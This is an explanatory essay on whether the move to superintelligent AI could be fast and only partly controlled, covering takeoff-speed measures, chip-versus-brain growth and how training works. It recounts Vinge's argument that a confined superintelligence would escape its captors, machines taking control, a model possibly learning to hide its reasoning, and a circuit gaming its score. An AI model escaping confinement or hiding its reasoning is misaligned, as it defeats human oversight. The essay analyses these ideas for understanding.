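# Arguments that the transition from insentient computers to superintelligent AI could be very fast and only partly under human control

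## What the claim says and where it comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No machine meets that definition yet. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that once machines come near human ability, they could become superintelligent very quickly, and that the people building them would have only partial control over what happened. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called it "the Singularity". Both names cover several claims that could be true or false independently, and much of the confusion about the subject comes from treating them as one.

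The argument has no single author and no official wording. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Genetic evolution is slow. The human brain has stayed much the same for many thousands of years.
2. Computing improves fast, over years and decades.
3. Human-level ability is no natural stopping point. It is where evolution happened to leave one species.
4. Machines can help to build better machines.
5. Nobody designs the resulting minds in detail. They come out of a blind process, meaning one that produces complex results by repeated adjustment and selection, with no one foreseeing the outcome.
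6. Nobody steers the process as a whole. Many firms and governments each make their own decisions.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce writes, "Genetic evolution is slow. Progress in artificial intelligence is fast." The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013) that the human level of intelligence is an accident of biological constraints, and compares humanity to a "very large and poorly organized committee" in charge of a fast-moving vehicle.

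The first four premises concern speed. If brains stay the same while computers improve every year, computers may eventually match them, but this bears only on when that happens. Without a natural stopping point at that level, computers would keep improving, perhaps at the same pace as before. Only the premise that machines help build machines gives a reason to expect faster improvement, so the case for a very fast transition depends mostly on it. The last two premises concern control.

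The claim combines two conclusions, one about speed and one about control, and neither implies the other. A transition would be fast but under control if one laboratory went from human-level AI to something far beyond it in eight weeks, halted after every new model to inspect it, and could stop for good at any point. Rival states could instead spend two centuries handing one job after another to machines nobody understands, each handover sensible taken alone, until no one could take any of it back. That transition would be slow and out of control. In practice, speed does make control harder. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that decisions would arrive on a timescale far shorter than human institutions can handle, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. This is a good reason to worry about speed and loss of control together.

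Whether the machines would do harm is a separate question. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) divides the debate into an Explosion thesis, an Unfriendliness thesis and an Inevitability thesis. It rightly treats unfriendliness separately, because a transition could escape human control and still turn out well. This is roughly the position taken in the earliest version of the argument.

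### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". It already contains several of the argument's premises. Butler contrasts the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants. He argues that human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things, because people keep and copy the machines that serve them and so breed better ones without meaning to. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors."

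Butler describes a slow takeover, which happens "in the course of ages" and depends on people throughout, because machines cannot yet reproduce without them. It is also beyond anyone's control. More men devote their lives to tending machines every day. Butler recommends, deadpan, destroying every machine at once, and says that if his readers find this impossible, that proves their servitude has begun. He expects the machines to be kind to people, as people on the whole are kind to horses and dogs.

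Alan Turing suggested a shorter timescale in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing's machines improved by learning, and the idea that they might improve by designing each other came from a former colleague of his.

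### Good's argument and the step it assumes

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argues that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

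The whole argument takes three sentences in the original. The proviso at the end matters because it shows that Good treated speed and control separately, taking the explosion as certain but making docility a condition. Some quotations omit it, including the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, which has a full stop where the proviso should begin.

The weak point is "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. The successor is a better designer, but the easy improvements have been made, so the machine it designs scores only 115. If each later gain is also half the one before, every machine designs a better one, as Good says it would, but the scores never reach 120. Suppose instead that each machine scores 10 per cent higher than its predecessor. After fifty generations the score has risen more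 than a hundredfold. Both series fit Good's stated premises. His explosion also requires the unstated premise that the designers improve at least as fast as the design work gets harder.

John von Neumann had been more careful in 1949. In lectures that Muehlhauser quotes, he described a critical size for automata, the self-operating machines of his theory. Below that size, machines that build machines produce ever simpler ones, but above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". This claim is conditional, and Good's successors have mostly gone back to treating it that way. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers states the missing step as a "proportionality thesis", which says that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks the most promising way to resist the argument is to hold that this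 thesis may be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who takes the explosion very seriously, likewise says the key issue is the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind results when the present one works on improving it.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that lack enough support. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives the example of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware capacity doubled about every two years (Moore's law), while the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold by one leading estimate. Ideas became harder to find, but the doublings continued because the industry spent more money and hired more researchers. Machines that can do research would also add researchers.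 The example therefore refutes the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but leaves open whether it would.

Good's argument also leaves the timescale open. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and takes five years to build, fifty generations take 250 years. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is smarter, from a speed explosion, and uses "singularity" for the former whether or not the latter accompanies it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His guess that the first one would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better. He asked of later machines, designed by earlier ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", an early admission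 that no person would be designing those minds in the ordinary sense.

### Moravec, Vinge and the question of stopping

Butler's Victorians had failed to notice what was coming, but the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason why people would keep going even if they saw it. In a 1988 book that Muehlhauser excerpts, he admitted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but answered that "we have very little choice". He argued that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition, and that a culture that stood still would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it could not deal with.

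*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA symposium, combines these arguments. It takes from Good the idea of machines building better machines, and it compares the pace of change with that of natural selection. Its timescale is shorter than any proposed before, as Vinge wonders what the world will look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. He also argues that even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, the military and economic advantage of each advance is so large that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

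Vinge is just as doubtful that people could control a superintelligent machine once it exists. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and he thinks the prisoner would find a way out within some years of their own time. He also doubts that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be effective would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would then favour.

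Vinge's paper contains the often-quoted phrase "beyond any hope of control", but a few pages later he is milder. He says humans are the initiators and are free to set the initial conditions, though, as with an avalanche, it may be hard to know which nudge is the right one. He also says that if nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off and the runaway would never come. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

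### Takeoff and how to measure it

Later writers use *takeoff* to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. They distinguish the *timeline*, which is how long it takes for the takeoff to begin, from takeoff speed, which is how quickly it happens after that.

The start and end of the transition are both vaguely defined. Chalmers once presented the argument in a talk as a series of steps, from AI to AI+ to AI++, each following "soon" after the last unless something got in the way. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers would not define any of the three terms. The complaint is fair and applies to other talks too, and people have tried to avoid this problem by measuring something they can count.

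In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People have since come to use "fast takeoff" more loosely, generally for anything that lasts months or less. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* describes the classic fast view as one in which AI takes over AI research and unfathomably superhuman AI follows within months. In the "slow" view it describes, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

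In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent times, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change on record. AI Impacts looked for past cases that would fail a test of this kind, in which the economy doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, where the records are thin.

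*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of a takeoff that would pass the test. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, and this, together with ordinary growth in human output, also doubles the economy. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. Yet if human output stays flat, total growth in successive years is about 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. Someone living through the second of those years might well notice only a boom.

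Speed is also separate from smoothness. A takeoff can be over in months without a *discontinuity*, which is a jump in ability well above what the earlier trend would have predicted. Suppose some measure of AI ability keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling after human level takes a month, then the thousandfold rise up to human level took about three and a half years, and the thousandfold rise beyond it takes about four and a half months. Anybody who knew the rule could have predicted every point on the curve. Similarly, in Planned Obsolescence's fast scenario, a graph of what the AI systems can do would rise rapidly but smoothly, while a graph of physical technology would stay nearly flat and then shoot up.

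This has made the terms confusing. Christiano's "slow" describes the shape of the curve as much as its duration, and he argued that under slow takeoff AI changes the world *sooner*, because weaker systems matter before the strong ones arrive. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which would be an improvement.

A deeper problem with Christiano's test is that world output reflects AI's impact on the world, not how quickly AI improves. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes the speed of that improvement from the speed at which the impact grows. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the test, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to stay roughly on trend until a superintelligent machine abruptly ended it, because regulation and slow adoption would keep the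 earlier systems from showing up in the figures. The problem remains even if his forecast is wrong.

People also disagree about whether anyone can choose the speed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that the safest combination is a short timeline with a slow takeoff, partly because an early start leaves less of a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that a new method could exploit all at once. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best case for that position. A reader replied underneath that takeoff speeds are "mostly a function of the technology, not company choices". If the reader is right, people do not control the pace, even in a takeoff slow enough for them to watch.

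### Whether the machines need to be conscious

*Insentient* means having no feelings or subjective experience, regardless of how capable a system is. For example, a chess program that beats every human player may feel nothing.

Vinge blurs the difference between sentience and superhuman intelligence. The first of his routes to the Singularity is the development of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, and he writes of networks that might "wake up". But his argument doesn't require computers to be awake, because the runaway would still follow if they were simply better than people at designing computers. The blurring does cause trouble when he considers objections. He allows that if either Roger Penrose or John Searle is right about machine minds, the Singularity may never happen. Penrose's objection would matter, since he denies that computation can match human mathematical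 insight. But Searle grants that a program might behave just like someone who understands Chinese, while denying that it would understand anything, so even if he is right, such a machine could still design its successor.

Pearce holds that digital computers are "still zombies", the philosophers' term for things that behave intelligently without being conscious. He says they were not subjects of experience in 1946 and still were not in 2012, so digital sentience made no progress over that period, even though memory and processor speed rose steeply. He sees no sign that researchers know how they might program sentience in future. If he is right, a takeoff could happen without any of the machines becoming sentient.

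Pearce thinks consciousness plays a fundamental part in how biological minds compute, and he reserves the phrase "full-spectrum superintelligence" for something that digital zombies could not bootstrap their way up to. This would limit the speed argument if consciousness turned out to be necessary for some ability that matters for building better machines or for getting one's way in the world. Price offers useful advice against relying on that possibility: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Price asks why an inability to appreciate the sublime should stop computers from controlling the environment far more effectively than people do. Likewise, an automated furniture factory's inability to do philosophy doesn't make it safer. Bostrom (1997) had similarly defined superintelligence by performance in practically every field, leaving open whether it ran on a digital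 computer, a network or cultured brain tissue.

Consciousness does affect how much the outcome would be worth. In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Good considered a future in which machines had replaced people and could not be conscious. Their society might remain complex and interesting, but no one would be there to take an interest in it. He valued this "zombie world" at zero, and ranked it above the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

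## Computing hardware compared with genetic evolution

The argument's first two premises, that genetic evolution is slow and computers are fast, are the easiest to check because people have measured both and found an enormous gap.

### How a population changes genetically

Children inherit a mixture of their parents' DNA, plus a few dozen new mutations (copying errors). Most mutations make no difference, some do harm and a few help. People who carry a helpful variant tend to leave more surviving children, so the variant becomes common over many generations. This process, natural selection, has no foresight, and its speed is limited by how quickly people have children. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) takes a generation to be 25 years, roughly the median for great apes and humans.

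A simple rule predicts how far one generation of selection moves a trait. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, gives it as

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average trait value of the individuals who become parents minus the average for the whole population. h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

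Suppose the average brain volume in a population is 1,000 cubic centimetres, and the people who have children average 1,020, a selection differential of 20. If heritability is 0.5, the next generation gains 0.5 × 20 = 10 and averages 1,010. The other half of the parents' advantage came from things like a good diet in childhood, which their children do not inherit. The population has therefore gained one per cent in a generation of 25 years, and it will gain another one per cent only if the same selection happens again.

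The equation is an approximation. Houchmandzadeh points out that it assumes that the parents' genetic values follow a bell curve, which nobody can observe directly. It can still make good predictions in wild populations. *Climate change and mammals* describes a population of American red squirrels in which the equation predicted that births would move 0.6 days earlier per generation. Researchers estimated the genetic change at 0.8 days, although others have criticised their method.

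DNA changes surprisingly little over long periods. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference* estimates that about 47 changes per 10,000 letters of DNA have occurred along each line of descent since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees fully separated, about seven million years ago.

### How hardware improves

Most current figures on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI systems, come from the research group Epoch AI. People often confuse the speed of a single chip, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the world's total computing power.

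Single-chip performance has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Engineers have fitted more transistors on each chip, improved chip layouts, and designed chips to work with less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. But common number formats for AI have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to go lower, so that part of the growth will not happen again.

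Better chips also cost more. Nvidia charged $5,700 for its leading chip in 2016, the P100, and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. But the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

Epoch AI has also calculated the performance per dollar of the chips people bought, weighting each chip by how much they spent on it. This has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The trend is uncertain because the data cover only three years and depend heavily on one product line, and Epoch's own range is 36 to 66 per cent a year.

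These figures also come from specification sheets, and a chip runs below its specified speed when data reaches it too slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that memory capacity and bandwidth had doubled only every four years, while computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years.

Total computing power grows fastest, because companies spend more each year and get more for each dollar. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. The combined computing power of all the AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in a year.

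If new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, then spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. This fits Epoch's estimates that buyers spent about $22 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. More than half of the growth in computing power therefore comes from bigger budgets and is not evidence of how fast the technology improves.

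### Brains and chips, each growing threefold

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Gingerich combined fourteen earlier studies, covering 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years, and fitted one trend to all of them. The natural logarithm of brain volume rose by 0.416 per million years, so tripling took

ln 3 ÷ 0.416 ≈ 2.6 million years,

or about 106,000 generations. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives similar figures, from 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals, over about three million years.

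For performance per dollar, growing at 49 per cent a year, tripling takes

ln 3 ÷ ln 1.49 ≈ 2.8 years.

Brains grew by about half every million years, while the computing a dollar buys grows by about half every year, which is close to a million times as fast. With the slower 2.5-year doubling time, computing per dollar triples in about four years, still well over half a million times as fast as brains did.

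| What grows | Rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hominin brain volume, past 3.2 million years | 1.5-fold per million years | 1.7 million years |
| Performance per dollar across chip generations, since the early 2010s | 1.3-fold a year | 2.5 years |
| Performance per dollar of the chips people bought, since 2023 | 1.49-fold a year | 1.7 years |
| Performance of one AI chip, since 2015 | 1.6-fold a year | 1.5 years |
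| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |

The figure of a million is misleading in one respect because, as Gingerich warns, evolutionary rates depend on the length of time over which people measure them. Over long periods, increases and decreases cancel out, and periods of little change lower the average. He finds that brain size hardly changed between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, or between 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago. He infers that the typical change from one generation to the next was about 0.15 standard deviations, over a thousand times the long-run average. A standard deviation is about 10 per cent of brain volume, so brain volume typically rose or fell by about 1.5 per cent per generation.

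If all those steps had gone upwards, brains would have tripled in size in about 72 generations, or 1,800 years. This was never realistic, because larger brains need more food and make birth more dangerous. But the calculation suggests that brains grew slowly mainly because selection seldom favoured larger ones consistently, and much less because heredity can't produce faster change. Even then, computing hardware would have improved about 650 times faster.

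*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) reads the fossils differently from Gingerich. It finds that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones, and it argues against long periods without growth separated by short bursts. This makes little difference to the average rate of growth. The paper also finds that brain size followed body size from one species to the next, so some of the tripling came with bigger bodies.

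A more serious problem is that neither quantity measures intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, no bigger than that of *Australopithecus*, yet it made sophisticated tools. The comparison also matches brain size with the price of computation. Comparing computation per dollar with computation per calorie of food would be fairer, but fossils cannot show how computation per calorie changed.

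### What people have argued from the gap

Vinge's explanation for the gap is that animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Under natural selection, "the world acts as its own simulator", so a bad variant has to fail in a living animal. People can imagine a change and think through its consequences, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as large a step beyond people as people were beyond other animals.

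This is a good account of why chips improve faster than brains do. Engineers test a chip design in software many times before it is manufactured, and they discard most of the bad ideas at little expense. The argument is less secure when extended to superhuman machines. A simulation can only show what follows from the knowledge that people or machines have put into it, and beyond that knowledge someone has to run a real test. Vinge's argument works best for problems like chess or circuit design, where the rules are known in advance.

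Moravec used the growth of hardware to estimate when computers would match the brain. In a 1998 paper he started with the retina, because engineers understood its function well enough to imitate it. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do a retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with an earlier estimate of Moravec's, that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years.

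By Moravec's measure, computer hardware had matched the human brain by 2005, when IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations a second. A single H100 chip can do about 2,000 trillion, although with much less precise numbers. Some people at the workshop thought that individual neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, and that the computers of 1992 could therefore have been ten billion times too weak. The fastest of those computers managed some tens of billions of operations a second, so matching the brain would take a few hundred billion billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. That is about 3,000 billion billion low-precision operations a second, so a single site is in the range of even the workshop's most pessimistic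 guess.

Blue Gene/L could not think, and in 2005 nobody knew how to write a program that would have let it hold a sensible conversation. Its owners used it to simulate nuclear weapons. Vinge had expected such a delay. He thought the software would take many false starts, so machine minds would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Moravec's method can be used to estimate when the hardware will be sufficient, but not how long people will then take to learn how to use it.

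Hardware and AI ability have also grown at different rates recently. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI ability, the best score rose by 6 points a year for older models. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ability therefore sped up just as the growth in new computing power slowed from its 2023 peak. This means that the ability of AI systems can't be inferred from chip sales, though hardware still matters. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch considers scale the main cause of progress.

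The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further than Moravec in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), treating biological evolution and technology as a single process that keeps speeding up because the products of each stage help to create the next. In his account, when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

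Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has not predicted hardware progress well. He wrote that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001. If that pattern had continued, the doubling time would now be well under a year, but for AI chips it is between 1.7 and 2.5 years. He also predicted that by about 2023 a thousand dollars would buy 20,000 trillion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. Going by Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025, a thousand dollars spent on AI chips buys about 175 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a hundredth of that. Hardware has kept improving exponentially, but its doubling time has not been getting shorter. Kurzweil's figure for the brain is also 200 times Moravec's. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between them, and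 at current rates hardware would take more than a decade to get from the lower figure to the higher one.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second, but at close to the speed of light in an optical cable. These figures are correct, and they show that a brain built from faster parts is physically possible.

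We learn very little about existing computers by comparing their speed with that of neurons. An ordinary office computer in 2005 already ran at around three billion cycles a second, which gave it the full ten-million-fold advantage, but it was not intelligent. Processor clocks have hardly sped up since then. Almost all the progress has come from doing more calculations at the same time. The brain makes up for its slow parts in the same way, with tens of billions of neurons all working at once.

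Even speeding up a whole mind has limits. Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Bostrom likewise distinguishes a mind that is merely faster from one that is better. Speed would matter a great deal for a mind that could already do research, since at a thousand times human speed it could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. But somebody has to build that mind first, which takes more than a faster processor.

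### A fairer rival

DNA may also be the wrong thing to compare hardware with. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* notes that human brains have become slightly smaller since the last ice age. In the same period, people went from stone tools to chip factories. They didn't need better genes to do this, because they could teach each other, write things down and build on what earlier generations had worked out. Culture was changing faster than DNA long before anyone built a computer, so people can become more capable even if their brains stay the same.

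World economic output is a crude measure of what culture achieves. On a logarithmic scale, computing performance per dollar grows about thirteen times as fast as world output, which has recently grown by 3 per cent a year. That gap would change a great deal if it lasted for decades, but it is far smaller than a million to one. Since chips are themselves a product of culture, the comparison is between one unusually fast industry and the average of everything else people do.

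It is only partly right to say that hardware "evolves". As Butler said, people breed machines by keeping the ones that serve them, and the chip market does work like that. But engineers vary their designs with a goal in mind, and they can take good ideas from a rival's chip, whereas a chimpanzee cannot acquire genes from a crow. Many companies also have to improve together. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. Each new improvement takes more deliberate research than the last, and chips would stop getting better if the funding ran out, whereas mutations happen without any. Kurzweil's word "law" makes this progress sound automatic, when it results from continuing effort.

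### Where biology stops being a limit

Price's use of the contrast is the most careful, and it depends less on rates than the others do. He observes first that human intelligence evolved under tight constraints: the brain has to fit through a birth canal, survive a mobile life in a dangerous world, run on a limited supply of food, and be something that mutation and selection could produce from earlier animals. Second, human intelligence has stayed essentially constant for many thousands of years. Third, machines face quite different constraints and may soon do the same kinds of things much faster and better.

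Computer builders are free to use far more power than any animal could get from its food. Price's 2013 essay puts the brain's energy use at about 1,000 calories a day, which is too high. The later figure of 20 watts, in Price's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, is closer and equals about 410 calories a day. A single AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as fifty brains, and Epoch AI puts the largest data centres at close to a gigawatt, as much as fifty million brains. So far, machines have beaten the brain by using more power rather than by being more efficient.

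Price's third observation needs more support, because being free of a constraint doesn't mean knowing how to use the freedom. He accepts that biology may have reached some fundamental maximum, or that people may be unable to work out how the brain achieves intelligence for the foreseeable future. A maximum seems unlikely, since the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, and it would be an odd coincidence if the best mind possible under that limit were also the best that physics allows. Price asks anyone who thinks machines must stop somewhere below the human level what biology did next, after fish or the early mammals, that no machine could do. He says he has no idea what the answer could be.

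The pace of biological evolution therefore doesn't limit how fast machines can improve. Brains evolve only as children grow up and have children of their own. Developers typically stop training their leading models on a given chip about four years after its release, when they already have a better one. How much more intelligent the models become in those four years depends on what people manage to do with the chips.

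## How training produces abilities that nobody designed

AI developers use their chips mostly to train and run neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a prediction. Engineers write the rules of the calculation, which can fit into a few hundred lines of code, but they don't write the weights, which determine almost everything the finished system can do.

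### One step of training

A new network starts with random weights, so its predictions are worthless. To train a language model, developers feed it a stretch of text, and it gives a probability to every word that might come next. The *loss* scores the prediction. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next, so a confident correct prediction scores near zero and a bad one scores high. The training program then works out the *gradient*, which lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

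w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.

A toy network has two weights, 0.3 and 0.6, and predicts whether "mat" or "moon" follows "The cat sat on the". It receives the earlier words as the numbers 2 and −1, multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, which gives a score of 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns this score into a probability of 50 per cent for "mat". The actual next word is "mat", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

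With this formula, the gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by the probability minus one. That makes 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 for the first weight and −1 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.5 for the second. If the learning rate is 0.1, the new weights are

0.3 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.40

0.6 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55

The score is now 0.4 × 2 − 0.55 = 0.25. The probability of "mat" has gone up to 56 per cent, and the loss has fallen to 0.58.

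Developers repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times or more, averaging over millions of words each time, until the network has made trillions of predictions. The text includes worked sums, chess games and computer programs. A network that can add predicts the end of a sum better than one that can't, so updates that bring it closer to adding lower the loss, and these updates accumulate. Nobody writes a procedure for addition, and the developers may not know that the network has learned one until they test it.

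After this stage, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task many times, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model did in the better attempts more likely. Suppose four of sixteen attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. A common method subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each, so a right attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. Every step in the right attempts then becomes slightly more likely, including any that were useless or lucky.

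If the checker looks only at the answer, the model can reach it by any method that works. OpenAI deliberately checks only the answer. Its chief scientist explains in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company tries not to train the model's written reasoning, because researchers read it to find out what the model is doing, and training it to look acceptable could teach the model to hide things.

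### How far this resembles natural selection

The e-book *Intelligence Explosion* calls evolution "blind and stupid" and contrasts it with a human programmer, who can find in a day something evolution never would. The contrast assumes that the programmer understands the program, and training matches neither evolution nor this kind of programming.

Training, like natural selection, favors changes only for their immediate effect. Each update depends only on the loss at that moment, even if a different change would lower the loss more ten thousand steps later. Both processes can still build something very intricate, because they keep what works and add to it.

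But gradient descent moves in a computed direction, whereas mutations are random and selection acts on them afterwards. This makes a large difference when a network has many weights. In a network with n weights, a random step typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the steepest way down. For a billion weights, that is about one part in 32,000, and half of all random steps increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradient, finds the steepest way down for all billion weights with roughly twice the computation needed to make the predictions. The gradient describes the slope accurately at the network's current weights, but not what lies further ahead.

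Natural selection also needs a population, while developers usually train a single network, so some researchers look for competition inside the network. According to "circuit Darwinism", circuits (groups of weights that work together) survive or disappear under training updates as organisms do under selection. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from this idea but came to doubt it, because its predictions depend on how one defines a circuit, and there is no settled way to tell where one circuit ends and the next begins.

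The biggest difference is that people choose the loss, the training text, the reinforcement learning tasks and when to stop. If a run goes wrong, they can return to an earlier saved copy. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, OpenAI says people still judge which research ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Training is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Breeders choose a trait without knowing which genes produce it, and they also get any other traits that come with it. For example, chickens bred to grow quickly often go lame.

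### The circuit that became a radio

An experiment from around 2000 shows how a blind process can score well by a method nobody had considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. Engineers normally use capacitors for the timing, but Layzell wanted a circuit without any. He put ten transistors in a grid of programmable switches. A computer generated wiring patterns, set the switches to match, measured the output of each physical circuit, and bred the next generation from the best. The target was 25,000 swings a second.

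Randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate, so at first selection had nothing to favour. Layzell therefore began rewarding any strong output, even noise. Ten of the next twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and the waves were steady enough to earn a good score during the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted. Nobody had given the circuits an aerial, but the printed tracks of the circuit board acted as one, connected through an open switch.

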